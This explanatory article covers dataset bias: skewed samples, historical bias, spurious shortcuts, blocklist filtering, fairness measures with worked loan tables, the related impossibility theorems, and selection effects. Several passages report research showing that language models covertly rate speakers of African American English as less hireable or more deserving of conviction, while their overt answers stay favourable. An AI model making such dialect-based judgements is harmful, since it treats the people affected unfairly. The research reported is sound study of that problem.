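# Dataset bias: how it arises in carefully collected data, how it is planted on purpose, and what corrects it

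## What dataset bias is, and what it means to call data clean

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and what it should represent, or an unfair pattern that the dataset records accurately. A model trained on the data learns the bias, and may then make more mistakes about one group of people than another, treat one group worse, or score well in testing but fail on new data. Bias can come from careless collection, but carefully collected data can also be biased even when every record is correct, and people sometimes bias a dataset on purpose.

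A dataset is a collection of records. In the simplest kind, each record has features that describe one person or thing, such as a borrower's income or the words of an article, and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give, such as whether the borrower repaid. A model is a rule that predicts a label from features. It usually contains many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the predictions fit the labels reasonably well. Developers train large models in stages. Pretraining is the first and largest round, and it uses general data. A language model in pretraining learns to predict the next word of text that comes mostly from the web, so the next word serves as the label. Later, smaller rounds, called fine-tuning, shape the model's behaviour for some purpose.

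### Three meanings of bias

People who call a dataset biased often mean that the sample misrepresents its population, which can happen even when every item in it is accurate. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs central to modern computer vision, is meant to represent all natural images. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) reports that about 45% of its pictures come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it do markedly worse at recognising, for instance, a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. TIMIT, a speech collection from the late 1980s, has a similar fault. According to *Datasets*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, 70% of its 630 speakers were men, 578 were white, and most worked for Texas Instruments. The makers also recorded a few speakers with foreign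 accents but left them off the disc.

A dataset can also accurately record an unfair state of affairs, which is called historical bias. Word embeddings, for example, are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and software computes them from which words appear near each other in large bodies of text. The embedding for "nurse" is close to those of words for women, and the one for "engineer" is close to those of words for men, because that is how people have written. A better sample of the same writing would reproduce the pattern more faithfully. *Datasets* calls such associations stereotypes and reserves the term "dataset bias" for incorrect associations, such as those that arise when arrest records are used to measure crime but reflect where the police patrol. A model learns both kinds of association in the same way, which is a reason to group them together.

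The remaining meaning is an accidental pattern that predicts the label only inside the dataset. The traditional illustration is an apocryphal story about a classifier that seemed to tell Russian tanks from American ones but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) provides a well-documented case in its audit of a popular collection for training fake-news detectors. The collection holds 21,417 genuine articles, all from the Reuters news agency, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the others, so a model can do very well by looking for it.

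Deleting the name barely lowers the score. Verma removed it, along with duplicate articles and a topic field that gave away the answer by itself, and a simple word-counting model's F1 fell from 0.994 to 0.981. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed fakes with false alarms.) Reuters' house style runs through the whole text and can't be reduced to a short list of telltale words. Verma then tested three models from this corpus on LIAR, an independent set of fact-checked political claims. They ranked a false claim above a true one between 54% and 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. LIAR contains short claims rather than full articles, so the change of format may explain part of the drop. But performance also fell in a test on new topics within the original corpus. A stronger neural network had used its extra capacity to exploit the shortcut and lost 12.9 points of average precision,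 which measures how well a model ranks fakes above genuine articles, while the simple model lost 5.2.

Shortcuts of this sort can come from the people who write the data as well as from its sources. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) studied collections in which crowd workers read one sentence and then wrote others that followed from it, contradicted it, or did neither. The workers often used negation to write a contradiction and added a purpose to write a neutral sentence. For a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was that she is *not* taking money for them, and the neutral sentence was that she is selling them to help provide for her family. A classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair could often predict the label, although the task is to judge how the two sentences relate.

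Computer-vision researchers use "dataset bias" in a still looser way, for any pattern that makes a collection recognisable. In 2011 Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to name which of twelve image datasets a picture came from, and it was right far more often than chance. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three very large web collections and reached 84.7%, where guessing gives 33%. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt that such results mean the collections show different things. Twenty expert humans averaged only 45.4% on the same task, while a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Saleknia and Sabokrou traced much of the signal to the images' original resolution, which leaves marks even after resizing. When they grouped pictures by content, the difference between the collections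 shrank almost to chance level.

Text collections have signatures too. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) fine-tuned a small language model to tell apart three web collections with similar filtering, and it was right 74.8% of the time. They first called these signatures biases, but switched to "fingerprints" because "bias" might make readers think of race or gender. A fingerprint does the most harm when it correlates with the label. In the fake-news corpus, the real and fake articles came from different publishers, so telling them apart amounted to identifying the source.

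### Four meanings of clean

"Clean data" also has several meanings. It can mean that the labels are correct or that the sample is representative. Developers of language models often mean that the text is free of objectionable content such as slurs and pornography. In security research, it means that nobody has tampered with the data. The particular concern there is data poisoning, the deliberate addition, alteration or removal of training data to change what a model learns. These properties are separate, and improving one can damage another.

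The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a very large collection of English web text for pretraining, shows how cleaning can bias a dataset. Its makers wanted to exclude offensive language, so they dropped every document that contained any word from a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that the blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Much of the discarded text was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 discarded documents, only about 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual, and other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Dodge and colleagues assigned dialects with a statistical model built on tweets, so the exact percentages are rough, but that imprecision can't explain such a wide gap. The filter made the corpus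 cleaner than the raw web, in that it contains fewer objectionable words, but also skewed it toward white-aligned English.

Later work finds the same trade-off. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and then ran several of the filters. The word list behind the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus removed 4.2% of sentences that named Western women and 2.3% of those that named Western men. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looked at sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The same word list had flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people as cisgender (not transgender). Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged content they read. That last figure is a weak estimate for the web at large,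 because there were only two annotators and the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

A dataset can be clean in all four senses and still be biased. For example, an accurate, representative, inoffensive and untouched record of an unfair labour market will reflect that market's unfairness.

### Where bias enters a system

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave the standard early account of bias in computer systems in 1996, before most of these datasets existed. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They required both conditions, so a systematic error without an unfair outcome did not count. By that test the Reuters tag is a defect and not a bias, which is one source of the confusion over the word. They also divided bias by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from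 society and its institutions, technical bias comes from the system's limits and design choices, and emergent bias comes from use, when the users or their circumstances no longer match what the designers assumed.

Suresh and Guttag divide the sources of harm in machine learning more finely, into seven that arise over a system's life cycle. The lending examples below are invented.

| Source of harm | Where it enters | What it might look like in lending |
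|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world, before anyone collects data | Employers have long shut one group out of steady jobs, so its members repay less often |
| Representation bias | The choice of population and the drawing of the sample | The records come from city branches, and the lender also serves villages |
| Measurement bias | The choice and recording of features and labels | Some branches log a late payment after one day, others after thirty |
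| Aggregation bias | The use of one model for groups that differ | Irregular income signals risk for office staff and means little for seasonal workers |
| Learning bias | The training objective and other modelling choices | The lender compresses the model, and errors rise mostly for the smaller group |
| Evaluation bias | The test data and the measures of success | The test set has so few members of one group that failures there do not show |
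| Deployment bias | The use of the finished system | A landlord uses the repayment score to choose tenants |

Friedman and Nissenbaum's "pre-existing bias" corresponds roughly to the top row. Two narrower terms are useful for the rows below it. Selection bias arises when some people or texts are more likely than others to enter or stay in the dataset, so the term includes bias from filtering. Label bias arises when the recorded label differs from the quantity of interest, and differs more for one group than another.

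Following data in this order, from the world through sampling, filtering and labelling into training and reuse, is useful in practice because a repair aimed at one stage often does not fix a fault from another. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague whose hiring model underrates women also adds more data on women, but his model does not improve, because his labels are people's ratings of candidates and more ratings from the same source reflect the same prejudice. The stages also form a loop, because decisions made with a model change the world that the next dataset records. The seven sources do not include deliberate tampering, though a person who wants to bias a model can act at several of these stages.

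### The loan example

An invented dataset of 1,600 borrowers in two groups, A and B, illustrates the arithmetic of these distortions. Each borrower has a strong or weak credit file, and the label is whether the borrower repaid.

| Group | File | Repaid | Defaulted | Total | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong | 420 | 180 | 600 | Lend |
| A | Weak | 180 | 420 | 600 | Refuse |
| B | Strong | 140 | 60 | 200 | Lend |
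| B | Weak | 60 | 140 | 200 | Refuse |

In this undistorted form, the table is correct and representative, and nobody has interfered with it. Group B is a third the size of group A but has the same proportions. The base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome to be predicted, is 50% in both groups. In A, 600 of 1,200 borrowers repay, and in B, 200 of 400 do.

For each combination of group and file, the learner predicts whatever most borrowers with that combination did. So it lends to people with strong files and refuses people with weak ones, in both groups. This rule is right about 1,120 of the 1,600 borrowers, or 70%, and no rule that uses only group and file can do better. The learner could treat A and B differently, but it doesn't, because the majority outcome for each type of file is the same in both groups. That will change only if some distortion of the data reverses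 one of those majorities.

### Three measures of fairness

Whether a rule treats groups fairly depends on what you compare. The usual fairness measures involve a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, for which the law restricts unequal treatment or people consider it unfair. Here, the protected attribute is membership in group A or B.

Demographic parity requires the model to accept the same share of each group, or P(lend | A) = P(lend | B). The rule accepts 600 of 1,200 people in A and 200 of 400 in B, which is 50% of each group.

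Equal opportunity requires the model to accept the same share of the people who would repay in each group. This share is the true positive rate, so the requirement is P(lend | A, repays) = P(lend | B, repays). The model accepts 420 of the 600 people who would repay in A and 140 of the 200 in B, so the rate is 70% in both.

Equalized odds also requires equal acceptance rates among people who would default. This rate, called the false positive rate, is 30% in both A (180 of 600) and B (60 of 200), so the rule passes all three tests.

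Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. Their first objection is that it permits a lender to choose well in one group and badly in the other. If the lender still accepts half of each group, but picks strong files in A and weak files in B, the true positive rate in B drops to 60 of 200, or 30%, and the false positive rate climbs to 70%. Their second objection is that demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor. If 60% of A and 40% of B would repay, a lender who lent to exactly those people would violate demographic parity. How much this counts against the measure depends on why the repayment rates differ, which can't be determined from the numbers alone.

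Equal opportunity also has a gap, which equalized odds closes by requiring equal false positive rates as well. Suppose the lender gets better information about group A and can now turn away 90 of the 180 strong-file borrowers there who would default, without rejecting any more of those who would repay. The true positive rates stay at 70%, so equal opportunity still holds. The false positive rate falls to 15% in A but remains 30% in B, so equalized odds fails. None of the three measures guarantees a useful model, since a lender who refuses everybody satisfies them all.

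Researchers often confuse two meanings of "bias": uneven performance across groups, and dependence of a model's predictions on a protected attribute. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 415 papers and found both meanings in use. Several papers cited one kind of bias as their motivation and then worked on the other. Equal opportunity and equalized odds concern uneven performance, while demographic parity concerns dependence.

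The difference matters when the data itself is in doubt. A lender can check demographic parity from its own decisions. To check the other two, it must know who would have repaid, and if the recorded labels are wrong, the measured rates will be wrong too. The loan table gives the true outcome for all 1,600 borrowers, but a real lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

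## Accurate records of an unequal world

Even if a lender knew every outcome and recorded each one correctly, its model could still treat groups unequally, because the records describe a world that already does. The Adult dataset, for example, contains records of nearly 50,000 people from the 1994 US census database and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. According to *Datasets*, almost all the Black people and almost all the women in it earn less than that, so a model can be accurate for both groups by predicting low incomes. A standard model predicts correctly for 85% of people overall, 91% of the Black people and nearly 93% of the women. A bank that used it to choose customers for a premium account would pass over nearly all the women, and someone checking only the accuracy figures would not notice.

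### Word associations and job statistics

Word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, contain a similar record. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, measured how closely this record matches human prejudices and official statistics. They used embeddings that other researchers had computed from 840 billion words of web text, with 300 numbers per word. If you picture each list as an arrow, the cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the words have little in common.

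Their method imitates the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair one set of words with another. In one version, the question is whether male names go with careers and female names with family. As Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) set out in a draft of the paper, each name w gets a score:

s(w) = average cosine of w with the career words − average cosine of w with the family words

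If "Paul" had an average cosine of 0.25 with the career words and 0.15 with the family words, its score would be 0.10. The effect size then compares eight male names with eight female ones:

d = (average s of the male names − average s of the female names) / standard deviation of s over all the names

The effect size d was 1.81, close to the maximum of 2 for two sets of equal size, so the scores of the two sets hardly overlapped. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the test shuffles the names into two new sets many times and counts how often the difference is as large, which happened less than once in a thousand shuffles. Human volunteers had shown the same association with an effect size of 0.72, but the two figures aren't comparable, because one comes from a sample of people and the other from a sample of words. The embeddings also reproduced harmless preferences, such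 as the one for flowers over insects. They reproduced harmful ones too, placing names common among European Americans closer to pleasant words than names common among African Americans.

Job statistics provide a check on the accuracy of these word associations. For 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues calculated how much closer the occupation's name was to female words than to male ones, and compared this with the percentage of women in the job in 2015 US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. For first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Terry, the correlation with census figures was 0.84.

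*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) found that associations in embeddings from older texts track the shares of women and of ethnic groups in American occupations from decade to decade. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) compared 62 occupations with British employment figures and found a weaker correlation of 0.57. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is about 81% in the first American test and a third in the British one. Still, "the embedding contains a stereotype about nurses" and "the embedding contains information about who works as a nurse" can describe the same numbers.

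### Why deleting the group fails

The simplest repair is to delete the protected attribute before training. It often fails because other features are proxies, which means that they reveal the attribute, alone or in combination. (People also call a label a proxy when it stands in for something else, as health costs may for illness, but that is a different fault.)

Suppose the lender in the loan example deletes the group column and keeps three yes-or-no facts: whether the borrower lives in certain districts, is on weekly pay, and has a prepaid phone. Each fact holds for 80% of group B and 20% of group A, independently of the other two. Any one fact is a weak guide to a borrower's group, because A is three times as large as B. Of the 560 borrowers in those districts, 320 are in B and 240 are in A.

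They are much stronger in combination. When the lender knows nothing about a borrower, the odds that the borrower belongs to B are 1 to 3. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 80/20, or 4, and each "no" divides them by 4. Three yeses therefore raise the odds to 64 to 3.

| Facts that hold | Borrowers in B | Borrowers in A | Chance of belonging to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 205 | 10 | 95% |
| Two | 154 | 115 | 57% |
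| One | 38 | 461 | 8% |
| None | 3 | 614 | 0.5% |

Guessing "B" whenever at least two of the three facts hold identifies the group correctly for about 90% of the borrowers. Real proxies overlap, since people in the same district often have the same employers, so each one adds less information than it does here. But real records have far more than three features. An auditor can measure how much these features reveal about a borrower's group by training a second model to predict the group from them.

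Training leads a model to use proxies for group membership when membership helps predict the label. In the undistorted loan table it doesn't help, because people with the same type of file repay equally often in A and B. Once past treatment has made the labels differ between the groups, the proxies become useful, and a model can recover much of the difference without the deleted column.

Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is the best-known practical case. Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters in 2018 that the company began building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. It trained the software on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as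 "executed" and "captured", which would be easy to miss when listing words to exclude. Amazon's engineers neutralised the terms they had found, but they couldn't guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways, and the company eventually disbanded the team.

Language models can pick up group membership from equally small hints. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took anonymised résumés and added one line about the alumni network of a college that was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). This line shifted the models' interview decisions, but the models' written reasons showed no sign of its influence. A college also signals prestige, so this result alone doesn't prove that race was the cause. Better evidence is that the gap between the two groups shrank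 when Karvonen and Marks neutralised the models' internal representation of race, which they had located with a separate set of texts. The gap favoured Black candidates, the reverse of the historical pattern among American employers.

### Equal reliability, unequal errors

Even if the lender removes every proxy and judges people by their credit files alone, history can still affect the result through those files. Suppose employers have long shut group B out of steady jobs, so that only 100 of its 400 members have strong files.

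| Group | File | Repaid | Defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| A | Weak | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| B | Strong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| B | Weak | 90 | 210 | 300 |

In both groups, people with strong files have a 70% chance of repaying, and people with weak files have a 30% chance. The learner therefore keeps its old rule of accepting people with strong files. The rule does not use group membership, every record is correct, and 70% of accepted borrowers repay in both groups. Yet the rule, which passed all three fairness measures in the original table, now fails all three. The lender accepts 50% of A but only 25% of B. Among people who would repay, it accepts 70% in A and 44% in B (70 of 160). Among people who would default, it accepts 30% in A and 12.5% in B.

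Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when base rates differ. In the proof, p is a group's base rate, here the share who would repay. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of accepted people who repay. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of good borrowers whom the model refuses, and FPR is the false positive rate.

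In a group of N people, pN would repay, so the lender makes (1 − FNR) × pN good loans. It makes FPR × (1 − p)N bad ones. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of bad loans to good loans is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Hence

FPR × (1 − p)N = [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR) × pN

and dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The base rates are 50% for A and 40% for B. If acceptance has a PPV of 70% in both groups, and the lender accepts 70% of the good borrowers in each, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.429 × 0.7, or 30%, for A and 0.667 × 0.429 × 0.7, or 20%, for B. Only the first factor differs, and it depends only on the base rate, so the lender can't change it by changing its model. To make the false positive rates equal too, the lender has to give up either equal PPVs or equal acceptance rates for good borrowers.

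The theorem settled part of a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called the tool biased against Black people because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had marked Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk mark was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova confirmed both claims in data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white ones reoffended within two years. With equal reliability and equal false negative rates, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. (A false positive here is a mistaken high-risk mark, which harms the person, while in lending it gives someone a loan.) The calculation takes the base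 rates as given, so it can't address a further objection to the tool, that these rates may partly reflect whom the police arrest.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for probability scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. Their first condition, calibration, requires that in each group, for example, about 70% of the people with a score of 70% turn out positive. The second requires that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who turn out negative. All three can hold at once only if the two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

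A short calculation shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its positives and x that of its negatives, with x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y). If the two groups have different values of p, x and y can satisfy both equations only when x = 0 and y = 1. That means a score of zero for everyone who turns out negative and 100% for everyone who turns out positive. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can almost meet all three conditions only if the base rates are almost equal or prediction is almost perfect.

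Neither theorem determines which condition to drop. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". To accept 70% of the good borrowers in B, the lender could approve 140 of the group's 300 weak-file applicants at random. About 42 of those loans would be repaid and 98 would not. Someone has to decide whether those defaults are an acceptable result of undoing past exclusion or a harm to the borrowers who default.

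### What a dialect gives away

The way a person writes can be a proxy for race, even though a language model's training data has no race column to delete. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested what language models infer from it. They took 2,019 tweets in the dialect and translated each into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" became a sentence beginning "I am so happy". They placed each text in a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities that a model gave to various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. A second set of tweets, without matched meanings, gave broadly the same results.

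The experiment covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives the models linked to African American English were more negative than any that Americans had chosen for African Americans in surveys going back to 1933. The models also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No court works like this, so the percentages don't estimate real harm, but the direction of the difference was consistent across nearly all the models. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against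 non-standard writing could not explain the results.

The same models described African Americans much more favorably when the question named them openly. A preprint of the study lists the five adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly to each group. For African Americans they were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant, and for speakers of the dialect they were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant.

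Part of the explanation is training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers it toward the kind they prefer. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the open associations rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The covert ones went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change well within what chance could produce. So the training had removed much of the prejudice that raters could easily see and left the rest in place. This is only one pair of models, and they may have differed in other ways. But the proposed mechanism is plausible, because common feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects alike. Feedback may even make the bias worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites work showing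 that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, often score text in African American English lower.

More recent models show the same split. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, yes-or-no questions about short texts. When a text was in African American English, all 19 were less likely to call its author hireable, by 31 percentage points on average. The gap was 69 points for "educated" and 77 for "professional" tone. When only a first name differed, all 19 favoured Black applicants over white ones on hireability, by 3 points on average, though 18 of them rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. The dialect gaps probably overstate what ordinary writing would produce, because Törnberg built the texts by applying a list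 of dialect features systematically, and Hofmann and colleagues had found that denser features bring out stronger stereotypes. The sample was also small, at 35 pairs of texts. These limitations do not as easily explain why names and dialect shifted hireability in opposite directions.

How a model is used also affects its dialect bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate matched tweets on 12 traits. The gaps between dialects grew when the models rated both versions together, as they might when ranking job candidates. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about half. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often made the side-by-side gaps larger, which seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues. The results may differ because the earlier study named a race, and models have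 had far more training in how to talk about race than about dialect. Fine-tuning one model to give both versions the same scores narrowed some gaps and widened others.

The problem extends beyond judgements of character. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open-weight models were more likely to continue in standard English even after a passage in African American English. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) describes other findings that models reason less well when the question is in African American English, and that they link Bavarian and Alemannic German to more negative adjectives than standard German.

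Tests of hiring that rely on names or stated gender would miss most of this. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) recounts a well-known field experiment in which American employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than identical applicants with Black-sounding ones. Language models now often show the opposite preference. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates, once they added realistic details such as a company's description of its culture. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews several studies with similar results for women, along with an exception. The models in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but still recommended paying her less. It is plausible, as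 Törnberg also suggests, that developers have corrected bias in the comparisons auditors usually make, and in some cases overcorrected it.

### Whether an accurate reflection is a bias

Some researchers object to calling accurate data biased. In educational and psychological testing, a score is free from predictive bias if it implies the same likelihood of the outcome for members of every group. The loan score meets that standard even in the version where employers have shut out group B. Caliskan and colleagues use "bias" for any learned association and "prejudice" for the unacceptable ones. They object to removing associations from an embedding because it destroys information. A historian who wants to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did a certain job needs exactly the associations that a recruiter should ignore. The prejudice may also return through proxies, and it's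 unclear who should decide what to remove, because ideas of prejudice differ between cultures and change over time. Caliskan and colleagues therefore prefer to leave the representation alone and control what the system does with it.

The best counterargument concerns how accurate records are used. When Caliskan and colleagues entered two Turkish sentences with genderless pronouns into Google Translate, it returned "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." The association between gender and occupation was accurate about the workforce, but the translation added genders that the original sentences did not specify. Any decision about a person that relies on an average for their group has the same problem. Whether a record is accurate also depends on what it is used to measure. A perfect record of whom a company hired does not show who would have done the job well, and a perfect record of repayment does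 not show how group B would have repaid with the same access to steady work. Using either record to judge what people deserve treats the effects of past exclusion as a trait of the people excluded.

The second position is more convincing for data that will inform decisions about people, and one can hold it while accepting that the data is accurate. Accuracy is also a weaker defence for some of the evidence. Labour statistics confirm the association for nurses and engineers, but no comparable statistics show that speakers of African American English are lazy or ignorant. In that case, the training text is at best an accurate record of what people have written, not of the people they wrote about.

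## Who and what is left out: sampling and filtering

A dataset of accurate records can still mislead if the missing records differ from the ones that remain. Some records never existed, because nobody photographed a group or because a lender never gave certain people a loan. Developers remove others when they filter the data. The same mathematics describes both cases. Each record has some probability of being in the dataset, which may depend on the person's group and on the outcome.

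### How selection changes the odds

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, worked out what this selection does to the data. Their result uses odds, which here means the number of people who repay divided by the number who default. For people with the same features in group g,

odds of repayment in the dataset = δ × true odds of repayment

δ = P(kept | repaid, g) / P(kept | defaulted, g)

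Selection multiplies the number of repaid loans by their chance of staying in the data, and the number of defaulted loans by theirs. It therefore multiplies the ratio of repaid to defaulted loans by δ, the first chance divided by the second. The formula assumes that the chance of staying depends only on group and outcome, which makes δ the same for everyone in a group, whatever their other features.

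Suppose the branches serving group B in the loan example keep the file of every default but delete other files after the loans are paid off, leaving only 40% of the repaid loans on record. Group A's records stay complete. Then δ is 0.4 for group B.

| Group B | Repaid | Defaulted | Odds of repayment | Learner's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong files, all records | 140 | 60 | 2.33 | Lend |
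| Strong files, after selection | 56 | 60 | 0.93 | Refuse |
| Weak files, all records | 60 | 140 | 0.43 | Refuse |
| Weak files, after selection | 24 | 140 | 0.17 | Refuse |

The learner still predicts whatever most borrowers of each type did, so it now rejects everyone in group B while approving people with strong files in group A, as before. The true positive rate in B falls from 70% to zero, although every remaining record is correct.

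The learner's rule changes abruptly when the share of repaid loans that survive falls below 60/140, or about 43%. At 45%, the strong files would contain 63 repaid loans and 60 defaults, and the learner would have kept its old rule. Selection can also err in the other direction. If every repaid loan survived but only 40% of the defaults did, B's weak files would contain 60 repaid loans and 56 defaults, and the learner would lend to the whole group.

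Testing the model on records from the same source would not reveal the mistake. Of the 280 surviving records from group B, 200 are defaults, so refusing everyone in B is right 71% of the time, compared with 70% for the rule for group A. The model therefore appears to work slightly better for B, but among the real members of B it is right only half the time.

Favier and colleagues proved that selection can also make a fair rule look unfair when fairness is defined as demographic parity. The original rule accepts half of each group. But only 116 of the 280 people in B whose records survive have strong files, so an auditor would calculate acceptance rates of 41% for B and 50% for A.

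Losing records at random within a group does less damage. If 40% of B's repaid loans and 40% of its defaults survived, δ would be 1, the strong files would show 56 repaid against 24 defaulted, and the decisions would not change. But a small sample can still mislead by chance. With only five strong-file borrowers from B in the data, there is about a one in six chance that most of them defaulted.

Favier and colleagues consider it plausible, though unproven, that selection contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The model it used to choose whom to audit rated people without Dutch nationality as riskier. The model's training data relied heavily on tips from the public. If people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch citizens who had done the same thing, fraud by foreigners was more likely to enter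 the data. That would make foreigners look more likely to commit fraud, just as the missing files make B look less likely to repay.

### Missing faces

Face analysis is the best-known case of a group suspected to be missing from training data. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial systems that classified people in photographs as men or women. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) says they used 1,270 pictures of government officials from three Nordic and three African countries. All three systems did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates up to 34.7%, according to *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020). Two systems did best on lighter-skinned men, but the third did best on darker-skinned men, so skin colour alone doesn't explain the results.

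*Gender Shades* measured the systems' errors but could not show what images the companies had trained them on, so it was an inference that those images included too few darker-skinned women. The systems were also tested on guessing a person's sex, which is a different task from recognising who the person is.

Face recognition software computes a similarity score for two photographs and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. A false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person, and a false positive is a match between two different people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which regularly tests such software, explains in *FRTE Demographics* why the two errors have different causes. False negatives depend strongly on picture quality. For example, poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a fixed camera may catch very tall or short people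 at a bad angle. False positives can differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent, because an algorithm may give pairs of different people from one group higher similarity scores than pairs from another. A single threshold then produces more false positives in the first group. NIST names under-representation in the training images as one possible cause.

In 2019 NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that these differences remained in the agency's latest results, although the ranking of the best algorithms had changed.

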